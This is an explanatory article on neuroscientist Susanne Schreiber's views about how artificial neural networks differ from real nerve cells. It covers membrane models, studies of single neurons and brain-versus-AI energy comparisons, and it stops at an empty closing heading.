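# Susanne Schreiber on how artificial neural networks differ from the brain

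## Who is Susanne Schreiber, and what has Schreiber said publicly about AI and the brain?

Susanne Schreiber is a computational neuroscientist, which means she studies the brain with mathematics and computer models. She is a professor at Humboldt-Universität zu Berlin and a vice chair of the German Ethics Council (Deutscher Ethikrat), an independent body that advises Germany's government and parliament on ethical questions. Both positions bring her into contact with artificial intelligence (AI). Most current AI systems are artificial neural networks, which are large sets of simple, connected mathematical units inspired by the brain's nerve cells. People therefore often compare AI systems with brains, and how far the comparison holds depends a good deal on what real nerve cells do, which Schreiber studies. She has published only a few short remarks on AI itself.

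### Research and career

Schreiber's group at Humboldt-Universität writes mathematical models of how the electrical state of a single nerve cell changes from moment to moment as signals reach it. The group then works out what a whole network of such cells would do. Her hypothesis is that the properties of the nerve cells themselves, and not only the connections between them, determine how the brain processes information. She likes to call these properties the "personality" of a cell. She described the hypothesis in the Bernstein Network's *Following your own scientific interests* (2023), the English version of an interview with her university. Researchers had paid little attention to the level of single cells, according to *Neurobiologist Susanne Schreiber, Vice-Chair of the German Ethics Council*, a 2021 press release from the Einstein Foundation, the Berlin foundation that has funded her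 professorship.

Schreiber aims to find principles of information processing that hold across species, according to *Moody Nerve Cells*, an undated portrait from the Einstein Foundation, and the animal she studies is often an insect. One project concerned the circuit of nerve cells that controls the fruit fly's flight muscles. Her group's calculations showed that cells with certain properties produce the correct flight pattern if they are linked by electrical connections rather than chemical ones. Schreiber told her interviewer that this was a surprise, because nobody had expected electrical connections to behave that way. Experimenters at the University of Mainz worked with the group to test whether the principle exists in the living animal. Ideally, she would like calculation to come first and experiment second, as it did here. She hopes that such research will, in the long term, help explain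 how epilepsies develop in humans.

In the notice for Humboldt-Universität's *HU-Podcast* (2020), Schreiber says she has always been interested in why our nervous systems look exactly the way they do. An evolved brain has to run on limited energy, and in many animals it has to keep working while its temperature changes. Schreiber's group builds both constraints into its models. Engineers who design artificial networks face neither constraint in the same form, which is one reason her research bears on the comparison with AI even where it does not mention AI.

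Schreiber studied biophysics, the physics of living things, at Humboldt-Universität. According to the speaker biography in EBRAINS's *Susanne Schreiber* (EBRAINS is a European digital infrastructure for brain research), she wrote her diploma thesis at Cambridge with Simon Laughlin, a neurobiologist known for work on how much energy nerve signals use. She spent the first half of her doctorate at the Salk Institute in California with Terry Sejnowski, who helped develop some early artificial neural networks in the 1980s, and finished it in Berlin. She became a full professor in 2015 and an Einstein professor in 2021, when money from the Einstein Foundation helped her university counter an offer from elsewhere. She speaks about nerve cells as a specialist, and about AI as a scientist who uses it and a member of an ethics council.

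### Nerve cells, artificial neurons and language models

A nerve cell, or neuron, receives electrical and chemical signals and sends out brief electrical pulses. It has a small voltage across its membrane, which changes as charged particles move through protein pores called ion channels. Incoming signals push the voltage up or down. If it rises far enough, many channels open almost at once and produce a pulse, in which the voltage shoots up and drops back within a few thousandths of a second. The pulse travels along the cell's output fibre to the synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. At a chemical synapse, the pulse triggers the release of a substance that opens channels in the receiving cell and makes a pulse there either more or less likely. At an electrical synapse, the kind in the fruit fly project, current flows directly from one cell into the next.

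In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts simplified the neuron to a switch. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025), they treated a neuron as a logic device that either turns on or does not, and a network of such "all-or-none" units can carry out simple calculations with true and false statements. For example, a unit with two inputs computes "A and B" if it turns on only when both inputs are on, and "A or B" if it turns on when at least one is on. Tomaso Poggio of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, one of the founders of computational neuroscience, told the magazine that McCulloch and Pitts were in a sense describing the first artificial neural network.

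The artificial neurons in present AI systems work with numbers instead of on and off, but they are not much more complicated. Each one multiplies every input by a weight, a number that sets how strongly one artificial neuron influences another. It then adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function, commonly one that leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative sums into zero. For example, if the inputs are 4 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and minus 0.2, the products are 2 and minus 0.6, and the neuron puts out 1.4. If the second weight were minus 1, the sum would be minus 1 and the output would be zero. An artificial neural network consists of many such units in layers, with the outputs of one layer serving as the inputs of the next, and how the network responds to an input depends on its weights.

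These weights come from training, which usually starts with random values. A computer feeds the network an example and measures the error by comparing the output with the right answer. It then calculates for every weight whether a slightly higher or lower value would have reduced the error, and shifts the weight a little in that direction. After many repetitions the errors are small, and the network can often handle examples that were not in the training material.

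A language model is an artificial neural network that developers train in this way to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. The text itself contains the right answer, so no person has to supply it. The World Economic Forum's *How does ChatGPT differ from human intelligence?* (2023) points out that training without explicit human supervision makes far more data usable. To write an answer, the model predicts one piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers usually then train the model further to answer questions and carry out tasks. ChatGPT, a chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, made such models familiar to the general public.

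Writers differ on how closely AI resembles the brain. Gabriele Lohmann, who works on AI and brain imaging, says in the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *AI doesn't really have a clue what it's doing* (2026) that current AI models "are modeled on the structure of the human brain". The World Economic Forum article describes several similarities in how AI and the brain learn, while the title of the Quanta Magazine article states the opposite view. These views conflict less than they may seem to, because an engineer can borrow the idea of many connected cells and still leave out nearly everything that happens inside a cell. Lohmann herself accepts the likeness in structure but denies that language models understand what they are doing.

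### The role on the German Ethics Council

The Ethics Council began its work in 2008 and deals mainly with questions from the life sciences. The federal government and the parliament, the Bundestag, each nominate half of its members. The Council chooses some of its own topics and takes on others at the request of the government or the Bundestag. Schreiber has been a vice chair since 2020. In July 2026 she was still one of three vice chairs under the legal scholar Helmut Frister, according to the member list in the Council's newsletter, *Infobrief* (Deutscher Ethikrat, 2026). Members serve four-year terms and can be reappointed only once, as Lammers (2024) notes in *Susanne Schreiber reappointed to the German Ethics Council*. Her second term began in the autumn of 2024, so it should end in 2028.

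The German Ethics Council's profile of Schreiber, *Susanne Schreiber*, lists four areas of focus for her work there: neuroscience, the "chances and risks of artificial intelligence", the use of patient data in medical research, and mathematical modelling in the life sciences. The profile also contains a personal statement in which Schreiber calls for an unbiased assessment of the facts and an analysis of the pros and cons. The statement is about scientific progress in general and does not mention AI. It also predates ChatGPT, since the Deutscher Ethikrat (2020) printed it in a supplement on the Council's members during her first term.

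The Council's positions on AI can't be assumed to be Schreiber's own, because the Council, which had 23 members in July 2026, publishes its opinions as a body. She was already a vice chair when it held the public hearing of February 2021, transcribed in the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Künstliche Intelligenz und Mensch-Maschine-Schnittstellen* (2021) ("Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Interfaces"), and when it issued its opinion on humans and machines in 2023, but this shows only that she belonged to the Council at the time. Other members have often spoken for it on such matters. Judith Simon, then also a vice chair, presented the 2023 opinion at an education fair in Cologne in March 2026. Aldo Faisal is the spokesperson for the Council's working group on neurotechnology, a topic close to Schreiber's field. The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who works on AI and on robot and machine ethics,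 took Simon's seat on 1 December 2026, according to the Deutscher Ethikrat's *Catrin Misselhorn in den Deutschen Ethikrat berufen*.

### Public statements

In order of date, these are the public appearances and portraits that bear on Schreiber's view of brains and AI:

- November 2020: a podcast of Humboldt-Universität about the "personality" of nerve cells. Its announced subject is the nervous system, with the brain of the locust as an example: a rise in temperature can abruptly change how the nerve cells there communicate.
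- 24 October 2023: an interview by Isabel Fannrich-Lautenschläger for Humboldt-Universität, which the Bernstein Network translated. The occasion was the award of the university's Caroline von Humboldt Professorship, a prize for outstanding women among its professors. The interview covers Schreiber's research, her career, the Ethics Council and, briefly, AI.
- 2025: the summit of EBRAINS, which announced Schreiber as a speaker.
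- Undated: the portrait by the Einstein Foundation, from a series that introduces scientists to the general public. It deals with the differences between nerve cells and mentions AI as a field that might benefit.

No interview about ChatGPT or machine consciousness is among them, though German radio and newspaper archives may well hold one.

Schreiber's most direct words on AI come from a single answer in the October 2023 interview. Fannrich-Lautenschläger had asked Schreiber what her concern was on the Ethics Council. She replied that research, including in the life sciences, advances society, but that every technical innovation also brings ethical conflicts. Asked for an example, she named artificial intelligence. She said that her own group uses AI and machine learning methods, and that neuroscience in particular is "very close to it". In her view, AI offers great opportunities, but the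 risks of its development must be kept to a minimum, and society needs to be "broadly informed about the light and dark sides" and to understand what AI is about.

Few people would dispute any of this. Schreiber did not say which risks or opportunities she had in mind, and she named no products, though ChatGPT had been public for almost a year. Her demand that the public should understand the technology is more specific, and it goes further than demanding that experts control it. It also fits her statement for the Council, in which the facts come before the judgement. Her answer does not compare AI with the brain. Her remark that neuroscience is close to AI could mean that the two fields share methods or that they share a subject. It more naturally means methods, because it comes straight after the sentence about her group's use of AI.

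In the Einstein Foundation's portrait, the study of nerve cells is meant to help AI, rather than the reverse. By identifying principles of information processing in the brain, Schreiber "hopes to bring about advances in artificial intelligence". The wording is the foundation's, so it is weaker evidence of her view than the interview is. In its short biography, *Susanne Schreiber*, the foundation does quote a comparison from her, but it likens nerve cells to people of different temperaments, not to the units of an artificial network. Still, the hope suggests that she sees a difference between the two, because research on living nerve cells can improve AI only if those cells do something useful that artificial neurons do not yet do, or do the same thing with fewer resources.

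## What does an artificial neuron leave out?

In the Einstein Foundation's portrait, Schreiber says that today's neural models, especially AI models, consider only which cells are connected, or "who talks to whom". She is convinced that the "personalities" of individual cells, including the speed of their ion channels, are also crucial to what the whole network computes. If she is right, two networks with identical connections can behave differently, much as a hot-tempered group and a lethargic group would reach different results in a discussion.

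The claim is about both AI and brains. The AI part is easy to check because one formula fully describes an artificial neuron.

### The artificial neuron

An artificial neuron with n inputs computes its output y like this:

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The x's are the inputs and the w's are their weights. The bias b raises or lowers the sum, which makes the unit easier or harder to activate. The fixed function f again turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. Suppose the three inputs are 2, 1 and 3, the weights are 0.5, minus 1 and 0.4, and the bias is 0.3. The products are 1, minus 1 and 1.2. Adding them and the bias gives 1.5, so y is 1.5. With a bias of minus 2, the sum would be minus 0.8 and y would be zero.

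Schreiber's description is therefore nearly right. It leaves out the strength of the connections, which is what training mostly adjusts, and the bias, which belongs to the unit itself. Apart from its connections, the bias is about all that distinguishes a unit from others in its layer, since they normally share the same f. The formula also doesn't include time. The inputs 2, 1 and 3 give 1.5 no matter how many times they have arrived before or what came just before them. AI systems do handle sequences, but usually outside the single unit, for example by feeding a layer's outputs back in as its next inputs.

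### The membrane equation

Schreiber's group describes a nerve cell with a type of equation that goes back to Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley, who published theirs in 1952. In short form it is:

C dV/dt = I − Σ g(V − E)

V is the voltage across the cell's membrane, and dV/dt is how fast it changes. C is the membrane's capacitance, its ability to store charge, and a larger C makes the voltage change more slowly. I is the current flowing in from synapses or an experimenter's electrode. The sum Σ runs over all the types of ion channel in the membrane. For each type, g is the conductance, a measure of how easily charge flows through the open channels, and E is the voltage at which that flow would stop. Every open channel pulls the voltage towards its own E. E is roughly minus 90 millivolts for potassium channels and roughly plus 50 for sodium channels, so potassium channels pull the voltage down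 and sodium channels push it up.

Suppose a cell has a single type of channel that is always open, with C equal to 1, g to 0.1 and E to minus 70 millivolts, in the units neuroscientists commonly use. If the voltage is minus 60 and no current comes in, the channel current is 0.1 times 10, or 1, and the voltage starts to fall by 1 millivolt per millisecond. If a current of 1.5 comes in, it exceeds the channel current by 0.5, so the voltage rises, at first by half a millivolt per millisecond and then more and more slowly until it levels off at minus 55. Even this simple cell's response to an input depends on its voltage at the time, which earlier inputs have affected.

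In a real cell the channels open and close, so g changes as well. Hesse, Schleimer and colleagues (2022), in *Temperature elevations can induce switches to homoclinic action potentials*, a study from Schreiber's group, give each kind of channel gate a variable m with its own equation:

dm/dt = (m∞(V) − m)/τ

Here m is how far the gates are open, m∞(V) is the value m moves towards at the present voltage, and τ sets how long this takes. In 5 milliseconds, the gates cover about 63 percent of the way if τ is 5 milliseconds, and more than 99 percent if τ is 1 millisecond. The voltage moves the gates, the gates change the voltage, and this loop produces the electrical pulse. Much of what Schreiber calls personality depends on the values of τ, g and C. According to Humboldt-Universität's podcast notice, this personality changes constantly.

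### What warming does to a cell

Changing the temperature is a convenient way to test the part of the claim about brains, because it alters a cell's properties but not its connections. Hesse and colleagues did this in three established models of nerve cells, where a rise of 10 °C makes the gates four times as fast and the maximum conductances 1.3 times as large. In all three, enough warming switched the cell to a different way of generating pulses, which the researchers call homoclinic, after a term from the mathematics of dynamical systems.

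Before the switch, an incoming signal shifts the timing of the next pulse most if it arrives midway between two pulses. After the switch, it has the most effect right after a pulse. The cell also becomes bistable: under the same constant input, it can either keep firing or stay silent, depending on its starting state. Both changes affect how a network behaves. The group simulated 100 cells that inhibit one another, and when it warmed them by 2 °C across the switching point, their firing became strongly synchronised. The effect remained when the researchers cut the connections to a random 20 percent, and when they warmed only half of the cells. In these simulations, warming changed the network's behaviour without changing which cells were connected, as Schreiber's claim requires.

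The 2022 study provides weaker evidence from living cells than Schreiber describes in the portrait. She says there that measurements with Dietmar Schmitz, a neuroscientist at the Charité hospital in Berlin, showed the change in mice and rats, in one third of a particular type of cell in the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. For the study, which Schmitz co-authored, the researchers recorded 38 cells in slices of mouse hippocampus, at about 32 °C and again at higher temperatures, mostly around 40 °C. They blocked the synapses with drugs so that only the cells' own properties affected the results.

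The measurement is difficult, and only three cells gave reliable enough results at both temperatures. When warm, two of them showed the expected signs, pausing irregularly in their firing and becoming more prone to synchronise, but the third did not. These results suggest that the switch can happen in a mammal's brain, but they don't show how often it does. The other 35 cells aren't evidence against the switch, since this analysis could not have detected it in them. The portrait's figure includes rats, so it may rest on other measurements.

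### Five cells that fly a fruit fly

The fruit fly project provides better evidence from a living animal. Hürkey, Niemeyer and colleagues (2023) report in *Gap junctions desynchronize a neural circuit to stabilize insect flight* that five nerve cells drive the muscle that pulls the fly's wings down. All five fire at the same rate, only about once every 20 to 40 wingbeats, but they fire one after another. Electrical connections link them, although such connections are usually expected to make cells fire together.

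Schreiber's group worked out how the cells could take turns firing instead of firing together. In its model, the connections must be weak and the cells must be close to the border between ordinary and homoclinic pulse generation. The connections in the fly are weak, since a voltage change in one cell causes a change only about 1 to 2 percent as large in its neighbour. In the model, the cells took turns when this figure was below 5 percent and fired together when it was above 21 percent.

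The experimenters in Mainz then changed the circuit genetically. When they removed the electrical connections, the cells lost their regular order. When they strengthened the connections, the cells fired together, and the wingbeat frequency fluctuated about eight times as much as usual. So the fly's wing power stays steady because the cells take turns.

These experiments changed the connections, so they don't test the role of the cells. To test that, the researchers gave the five cells more of a potassium channel called Shab, nearly doubling the Shab current. The model predicted that the cells would then tend to fire together. Synchrony did increase, but only somewhat. The median of an index of synchrony for one pair of cells was 0.43 in eight normal flies and 0.52 in ten altered ones, a difference that just reached statistical significance. In the simulated network, the index had risen to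 0.99. The researchers attributed the variation between flies to differences in how much extra Shab each animal made and in its other channels. Reducing the Shab current by about 70 percent had no clear effect on synchrony, as the model had also predicted.

A reader could not predict this circuit's rhythm from its wiring diagram alone, and would probably expect the wrong one. This supports Schreiber's view of brains, at least for small circuits. But it is weak evidence about AI, because an engineer who wanted five signals to take turns could program a simple counter.

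### How many artificial neurons does one cell need?

A more direct comparison is to train an artificial network to imitate a single nerve cell and see how large the network has to be. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) did this in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, using a detailed computer simulation of a rat pyramidal cell, a common type of nerve cell in the cortex. Such a cell receives thousands of inputs on its dendrites, the branches that collect incoming signals. The artificial network had to use those inputs to predict the simulated cell's pulses to the millisecond.

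The researchers did a trial run with a much simpler textbook model, in which a cell adds up its inputs, gradually loses their effect and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A network with a single hidden unit between input and output imitated it almost perfectly. For the pyramidal cell, they needed seven layers of 128 units each. That network scored 0.991 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The journal version, *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers. Most of these networks had about 1,000 artificial neurons, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Computationally Complex Is a Single Neuron?* (2021).

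Most of the difficulty came from one molecule in the dendrites, the NMDA receptor. It opens fully only if it receives a chemical signal and the voltage around it is already raised, for instance because neighbouring synapses have just been active. So the effect of one input depends on the others nearby, whereas in a weighted sum each input adds the same amount regardless of the others. The receptor also stays active for tens of milliseconds, so the order of the inputs matters. When the researchers removed the NMDA receptors from the simulation, one hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

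Beniaguev and colleagues describe the figure of 1,000 as an upper bound on the size of the network needed, because their training might have missed a smaller one. It doesn't mean that a nerve cell is 1,000 times as complex as an artificial neuron. In *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023) present a smaller model that imitated the same simulated cell with about 8,000 adjustable numbers, compared with about 10 million in the earlier network. Their model groups neighbouring inputs into branches and keeps up to about 20 internal memory values that fade at different speeds. An LSTM, a network type from 1997 whose units have a memory, imitated the cell with 266,000 adjustable numbers.

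Much of the original network's size therefore only made up for its lack of memory. This weakens the headline figure but supports Schreiber's argument, because a changing inner state and its time constants made the small model work, and the membrane equation has both while the artificial neuron has neither.

The cell may be more complex than these studies show. Grace Lindsay, a computational neuroscientist at University College London, pointed out in the magazine that the 2021 study compares one model with another, and that nobody can yet record everything that goes into and comes out of a real cell. The type of cell also matters. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* compares a simulated human cell with a simulated rat cell from the same layers of the cortex, and artificial networks imitated the human cell less accurately than the rat cell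 at every depth tested.

### Can many simple units do the same work?

The obvious reply to Schreiber is that an artificial network can leave out a biological detail without losing the ability that detail provides. If 1,000 artificial neurons can stand in for one nerve cell, a designer can use 1,000 artificial neurons. Mathematicians proved in 1989 that a network with one hidden layer and enough units can approximate any continuous function over a limited range as closely as one likes.

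Simple units can together produce interactions between inputs, such as multiplication, that a single weighted sum can't. With the function f used above, a unit's output is flat up to some point and then rises in a straight line. Adding up several such outputs gives a line with bends in it, and a line with enough bends can follow any curve. Two units can follow y = x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most about 0.06, and ten units reduce the error to 0.0025. A network that can square numbers can also multiply them, because xy is half of (x + y)² − x² − y².

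The study by Beniaguev and colleagues supports the reply, since their network learned to imitate the cell and ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation. Networks of simple units have also beaten the human world champions at chess and Go and predicted the structures of almost all known proteins, as Quanta Magazine noted in 2025. Their designers put the complexity between the units. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) makes this point about transformers, the design behind most language models, and contrasts them with pyramidal cells, where much of the complexity lies within a single unit.

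I find no good answer to this reply as far as sheer ability goes.

However, the theorem doesn't specify how many units are enough or guarantee that training will find the right weights. Michael London told the magazine in 2021 that his team had tried many network designs and "mostly failed". A single very wide layer might also work, but would probably need far more data and training time. The theorem covers only inputs and outputs, so nothing about energy use or consciousness follows from it.

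Schreiber's claim then comes down to whether a network with a fixed total number of adjustable values does better with many simple units or fewer complex ones. Spieler, Martius and Levina (2026) tested this in *Scaling Laws and Tradeoffs in Recurrent Networks of Expressive Neurons*, using networks in which they could vary the number of units and the complexity of each unit separately. The networks had to add two spoken digits in one task and predict the next character of Wikipedia text in the other. With that total held constant, units of intermediate complexity did best on both tasks. Very simple units each carried too imprecise a signal, while making units very complex left the network with too few. When the researchers quadrupled the number of adjustable values in the text task, the best network went from 512 units with 15 memory values each to 1,024 units with 25.

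This is the best evidence so far that AI's very simple units may be a poor choice, but it comes from one family of fairly small networks, and the researchers say that their training set-up and the hardware may have shifted the exact optimum. It also doesn't favour copying the cell in full. Srikanth Ramaswamy of Newcastle University and his team found in preliminary work that artificial neurons with varied firing rates learned better. But he told Quanta Magazine that researchers need to find a "sweet spot", because too much biological detail takes too much computing power.

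The omitted detail may also matter more for learning than for computing. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that learning in a living cell can change only the synapses, which correspond to the first layer of their network, while the deeper layers stand for the cell's fixed machinery. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (2026) argues that dendrites with separate compartments are necessary for each synapse to learn well from local signals. Artificial networks aren't restricted to local signals, because the computer that trains them can calculate each weight's correction from the whole network's error.

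## Does the brain learn from less data and run on less energy?

Even if a network of simple artificial neurons can do what a nerve cell does, it may need more energy or more examples to do it. Schreiber has spoken about energy, but she does not discuss how brains or AI systems learn in either the 2023 interview or the Einstein Foundation's portrait.

In the Bernstein Network's version of the interview, Schreiber calls the brain "one of the most energy-intensive organs of all". She planned to spend her prize money on equipment for studying the tiny structures that supply nerve cells with energy. In the Einstein Foundation's portrait, her example of energy efficiency is the grasshopper, which uses a network of around 100 cells to process sounds and recognise mates by their song. She says that the human auditory cortex works on similar principles and that both systems keep electrical activity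 to a minimum, although mammals extract much more information from a sound.

She connects this to AI through microchips modelled on neural networks, which she says "face very similar problems to the brain" because they must save energy, use their space well and work at different temperatures. Her group has studied how grasshoppers cope with changing temperatures. Roemschied, Eberhard and colleagues (2014) found in *Cell-intrinsic mechanisms of temperature compensation in a grasshopper sensory receptor neuron* that warming by 10 °C makes the insect's hearing cells fire only about 1.5 times as fast. Their models showed that a cell can achieve this stability without help from the network.

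### Why signals cost energy

During a pulse, sodium ions flow into the cell and potassium ions flow out. The cell has to move them back, or the differences in concentration that drive the pulses would gradually disappear. A protein called the sodium-potassium pump does this, using one molecule of ATP, the cell's fuel, for every three sodium ions it removes. Signals arriving at synapses also let sodium in, so a cell uses energy to receive signals as well as to send them.

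In *Function and energy consumption constrain neuronal biophysics in a canonical computation*, Remme, Rinzel and Schreiber (2018) calculated how much energy a type of brainstem cell uses to compare when a sound reaches each ear. In their model, a steady tone caused a sodium current of about 3 billionths of an ampere, or nearly 19 billion ions a second. A cell uses one ATP molecule to pump out three sodium ions, so this current would require roughly 6.2 billion ATP molecules a second for one cell.

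The researchers then varied the length of the cell's two dendrites. The cell located sounds best when they were about 150 to 190 micrometres long, while its energy use rose steadily with their length. Real cells have dendrites of about 150 micrometres, at the end of the best range that uses the least energy. The researchers conclude that the cell saves energy only as far as its function allows. But evolution has not reduced the cell's energy use as far as possible. In theory, small cells without dendrites, like those in birds, could do the job well with far less energy.

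### How few signals can a cell get by with?

Schreiber began working on this early in her career. Schreiber, Machens and colleagues (2002), in *Energy-Efficient Coding with Discrete Stochastic Events*, calculated how many ion channels a cell should use to pass on a signal. In their model the input sets the probability that each of N sodium channels opens. Because the channels open at random, the number of open ones fluctuates and blurs the signal. More channels average out the fluctuations, but every open channel costs energy. For inputs that follow a bell curve, the information I in bits and the energy E are approximately:

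I = ½ log₂(1 + Nσ² / (x(1 − x)))

E = b + xN

Here x is the average probability that a channel opens, and σ is how much this probability varies with the input. The fixed amount of energy the cell uses just to be ready is b, measured in units of the energy one open channel uses.

With x at 0.5, σ at 0.16 and the fixed energy use b at 2,000, all values from the paper, a cell with 100 channels transmits 1.7 bits for 2,050 units of energy. With 1,000 channels it transmits 3.3 bits for 2,500 units, almost twice the information for 22 percent more energy. Doubling the channels to 2,000 adds 15 percent to the information but 20 percent to the energy, so the cell transmits less information per unit of energy. The most efficient number in this example is around 1,000. It rises if the fixed energy use rises, and falls if the input is noisy.

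The researchers also identified the signals that carry the most information when energy is limited. If energy is plentiful, the best signals tend to open nearly all of the channels or nearly none, because the fluctuations are largest in between. If energy is scarce, the cell keeps most channels closed and only rarely opens many. This is one explanation for the low electrical activity that Schreiber describes in the grasshopper. The model can't predict the right number of channels for a real cell, because it leaves out the speed of the channels and the energy needed to send signals over a distance, and no data existed on the fixed energy use of a single cell.

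Whole networks can save energy in a similar way. If exactly one of 100 cells fires at a time, the network can send 100 different messages, which is 6.6 bits per pulse. If 50 cells fire together, there are about 10²⁹ possible patterns, or 96 bits, but only 1.9 bits per pulse. Neuroscientists call it sparse coding when few cells fire at a time. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* describes sparse coding as energy-efficient but adds that researchers have not yet confirmed it in the cerebral cortex. Ordinary AI chips usually save little energy when a unit is silent, because they carry out the multiplication even when the input is zero.

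### A day of brain energy, counted in AI requests

The human brain needs about 20 watts, according to *Energy-efficient thinking* (2025), a news item from the Frankfurt Institute for Advanced Studies (FIAS). That is 480 watt-hours (Wh) a day. Bahi (2026), in *TokWatt*, compiled 134 published estimates of the energy AI systems use and arrived at 0.34 Wh for a short chat answer. So a brain uses about as much energy in a minute as one short answer, and about as much in a day as 1,400 of them. Google measured 0.24 Wh for a typical request to its Gemini chatbot, which would raise the daily number to 2,000.

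The result is quite different for longer work. The energy figures below are from Bahi, and the last two columns are based on the brain's power use of 20 watts.

| Use | Energy (Wh) | Range (Wh) | Number per brain-day | Equivalent brain time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 | 1,400 | 1 minute |
| Answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 | 1.1–34 | 100 | 14 minutes |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 | 3 | 7.5 hours |
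| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 | 1,200–5,900 | 0.2 | 4.5 days |

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. An agent calls a language model many times, running programs or searching files between calls. In both cases, the text the model has to take into account keeps growing. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from the coding agent GitHub Copilot, where the median request contains 68,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 750 to 1,050 in chat. The computer has already stored results for about 93 percent of those 68,000 tokens from earlier calls, so it only has to process about 5,000.

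The processor also wastes energy when it sits idle, waiting for an agent's other programs to run. In measurements for *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026), an agent working through its steps one at a time used 63 times as much energy per token of output as a fully loaded server answering many requests together.

The agent figures are the least certain in the table. The 150 Wh figure comes from one analyst's estimate, based on usage logs, and no company discloses how much energy rereading stored text uses. *Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a review, calls the energy use of agents "largely unexplored".

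None of these figures includes training. Meta reported that training the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 took 30.84 million processor hours, on processors rated at 700 watts. That comes to about 21.6 million kilowatt-hours, not counting cooling or failed experiments. A human brain running at 20 watts uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours in 20 years, so the training run used about as much energy as 6,000 brains use in that time.

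But a company trains a model once and then serves millions of people, whereas every human brain has to learn for itself. If a model that took this much energy to train answered a billion requests a day for a year, training would add 0.06 Wh to each request, and the energy a brain uses in a day would still be enough for 1,200 short answers. At 10 million requests a day, training would add 5.9 Wh to each, and the brain's daily energy would be enough for 77. Training therefore adds the most energy per answer for models that few people use or that a company soon replaces.

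The comparison can also favour the machine if one counts energy per finished task. A person who spends ten minutes writing a paragraph uses 3.3 Wh in the brain alone, ten times as much as a short chat answer takes. The brain accounts for about a fifth of the resting body's energy use, so the whole body needs around 100 watts and uses 150 Wh in an hour and a half. An agent that finishes a day's work using 150 Wh would therefore use less energy than the person. However, the person's body would use most of its energy even without the work, so giving the work to a machine doesn't save that energy.

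An agent's energy use per goal also depends on how often it succeeds. *When Is Smaller Greener?* (2026) describes work by Panigrahy and Tyagi, who divide the total energy of all attempts, including failures, by the number of goals achieved. By this measure, agents used about four times as much energy as a single call to a model on the same tasks. But they used less than the single call when they could call a tool instead of generating a long text.

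I think whether the brain is more energy-efficient than AI depends on the task. The brain does everything a person does, including seeing, moving and learning, on 20 watts, and no AI system comes close to that. But AI often uses less energy than the brain to produce a page of text.

### Chips modelled on nerve cells

Some engineers want to use neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate features of nerve cells, to close the energy gap with the brain. Many of these chips send brief pulses and do little work when no pulse arrives. They also keep memory close to the circuits that calculate, which reduces the energy needed to move data.

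The German technology publication heise (2026) makes the case for them by comparing the brain with the supercomputer El Capitan. El Capitan performs about 1.7 exaflops (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second) on 29.6 megawatts, while heise puts the brain at about 1 exaflop on 20 watts. Per calculation, the brain would then be about 870,000 times as efficient. That figure is only as reliable as the estimate of the brain's speed, and the brain doesn't calculate with decimal numbers as a computer does. If its equivalent speed were a thousand times lower, the brain would be about 870 times as efficient.

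Neuromorphic chips have gained much less than this so far. In 2024 Intel presented Hala Point, a system that consumes up to 2,600 watts and has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, compared with about 86 billion nerve cells in the brain. In 2025 researchers adapted a small language model with 370 million weights to Loihi 2, the Intel chip on which Hala Point is based. In preliminary results, it produced text up to three times as fast as comparable conventional models on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. The model was hundreds of times smaller than the leading ones, so the result doesn't show that the saving would hold for those. Schreiber is right that chips and brains face similar problems, but chips don't yet solve them nearly as well.

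### Backpropagation and synapses

In training, the computer uses backpropagation to calculate each weight's share of the error, starting at the output and working backwards. For example, two artificial neurons in a row might receive an input of 2. The first weight is 0.5, so the first neuron puts out 1. The second weight is 3, so the second neuron puts out 3. If the right answer is 2, the error is 1.

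1. The second weight received an input of 1, so its share is the error times 1, which is 1.
2. The first weight received an input of 2, but its effect passed through the second weight. Its share is the error times 3 times 2, which is 6.
3. The computer shifts each weight by a small fraction of its share, here one hundredth. The weights become 0.44 and 2.99.
4. With the same input, the output is now about 2.63, closer to 2.

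To correct the first weight, the computer had to use the second one. In a large network, it needs the weights of all the later layers for each correction. It repeats this over a fixed collection of text, and the weights normally don't change after training. A chatbot can use what someone told it earlier in a conversation because that text is still part of its input.

A synapse has no obvious way to get such information about distant connections, so it changes in response to what happens nearby. Many synapses strengthen if the receiving cell fires within some tens of milliseconds after a signal arrives, and weaken if it fires shortly before. Chemical signals such as dopamine, which can reach many cells at once, may amplify or block these changes. The changes happen while the animal acts, so a brain has no separate training phase.

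In *How AI Can Learn Better*, Nickl interviewed Benjamin Grewe, a neuroscientist in Zurich who wants to replace backpropagation with simple local rules. Grewe objects that backpropagation adjusts every parameter in the network for each task, as if every synapse in the brain had to learn whenever a person does something new. He also says that today's AI always uses the whole system, but this is no longer true of many large models. The largest version of Qwen3, which Alibaba released in 2025, uses about 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters for each token.

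Grewe's networks learn separate modules, for instance one for gravity and one for the bodies it acts on. He says they can still predict how the bodies move when one is removed, and that conventional systems often fail at this. But he describes the work as at an early stage and on relatively simple tasks. All the leading language models were trained with backpropagation, so even if the brain's way of learning is better, people may not yet know how to build it.

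### A child's words and a model's words

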